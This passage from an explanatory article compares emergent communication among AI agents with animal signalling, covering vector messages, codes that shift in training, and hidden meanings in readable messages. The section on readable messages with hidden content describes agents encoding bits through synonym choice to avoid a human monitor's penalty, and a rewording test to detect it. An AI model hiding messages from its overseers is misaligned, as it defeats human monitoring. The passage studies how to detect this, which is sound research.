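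The units can also be harder to find than in these games, which give agents a fixed set of symbols. Some agents exchange continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers that can take any value. These messages might form clusters or shade into one another like the calls of laboratory mice, and small differences between vectors might matter to the receiver. Swapping still works, because the experimenter can change one number slightly and measure the receiver's response.

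Codes can change during training as well. Chrupała (2026), in *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, simulated colonies of bee-like agents whose dances at first pointed directly at food. When a vertical comb brought other advantages, colonies evolved dances that showed direction relative to gravity. Under favourable settings, they switched reliably and without a breakdown in communication. A code can therefore change while its success rate stays steady, and an analyst who combined messages from the whole simulation would mix two codes. Researchers can avoid this by stopping training before they collect messages. Biologists can't stop humpback song from changing, but they can analyse each year's recordings separately.

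### Readable messages with hidden content

Agents that play naming games start with meaningless symbols, whereas those built on large language models start with a human language. The difficulty with the latter may be that a message means more than it appears to. Cope and McBurney describe recent research on covert signalling among such agents trained together. They cite a 2024 paper by Mathew and colleagues, including Cope, in which messages that looked readable carried a second, hidden meaning.

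These laboratory experiments show that training can produce hidden messages, but they don't measure how often deployed agents exchange them. The small games resemble deployed systems even less, because their agents have only a few symbols, one task and no prior language.

Ordinary text can hide a message. If an email has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of words can carry ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 hidden messages. Agents might learn such a code in training if sharing something raised their reward but a human monitor would penalise them for saying it openly.

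Cope and McBurney suggest that their approach might help decode covert languages, though they haven't tested it on any. An observer could look for actions that the visible text gave the receiver no reason to take. Swapping is a more direct test. The experimenter rewrites a message in different words with the same plain meaning, then reruns the receiver. If the receiver acts differently, it may have been using the wording as a code. Language models can also be sensitive to wording for ordinary reasons, so the experimenter should give both versions to a similar model that never trained with the sender. If there is a hidden code, the change in wording should affect the receiver much more than the other model.

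A company that runs the agents can do this because it can rerun its own models. An outside researcher with only saved conversations would have to rely on correlations, as biologists do when they have recordings but can't do playback experiments.
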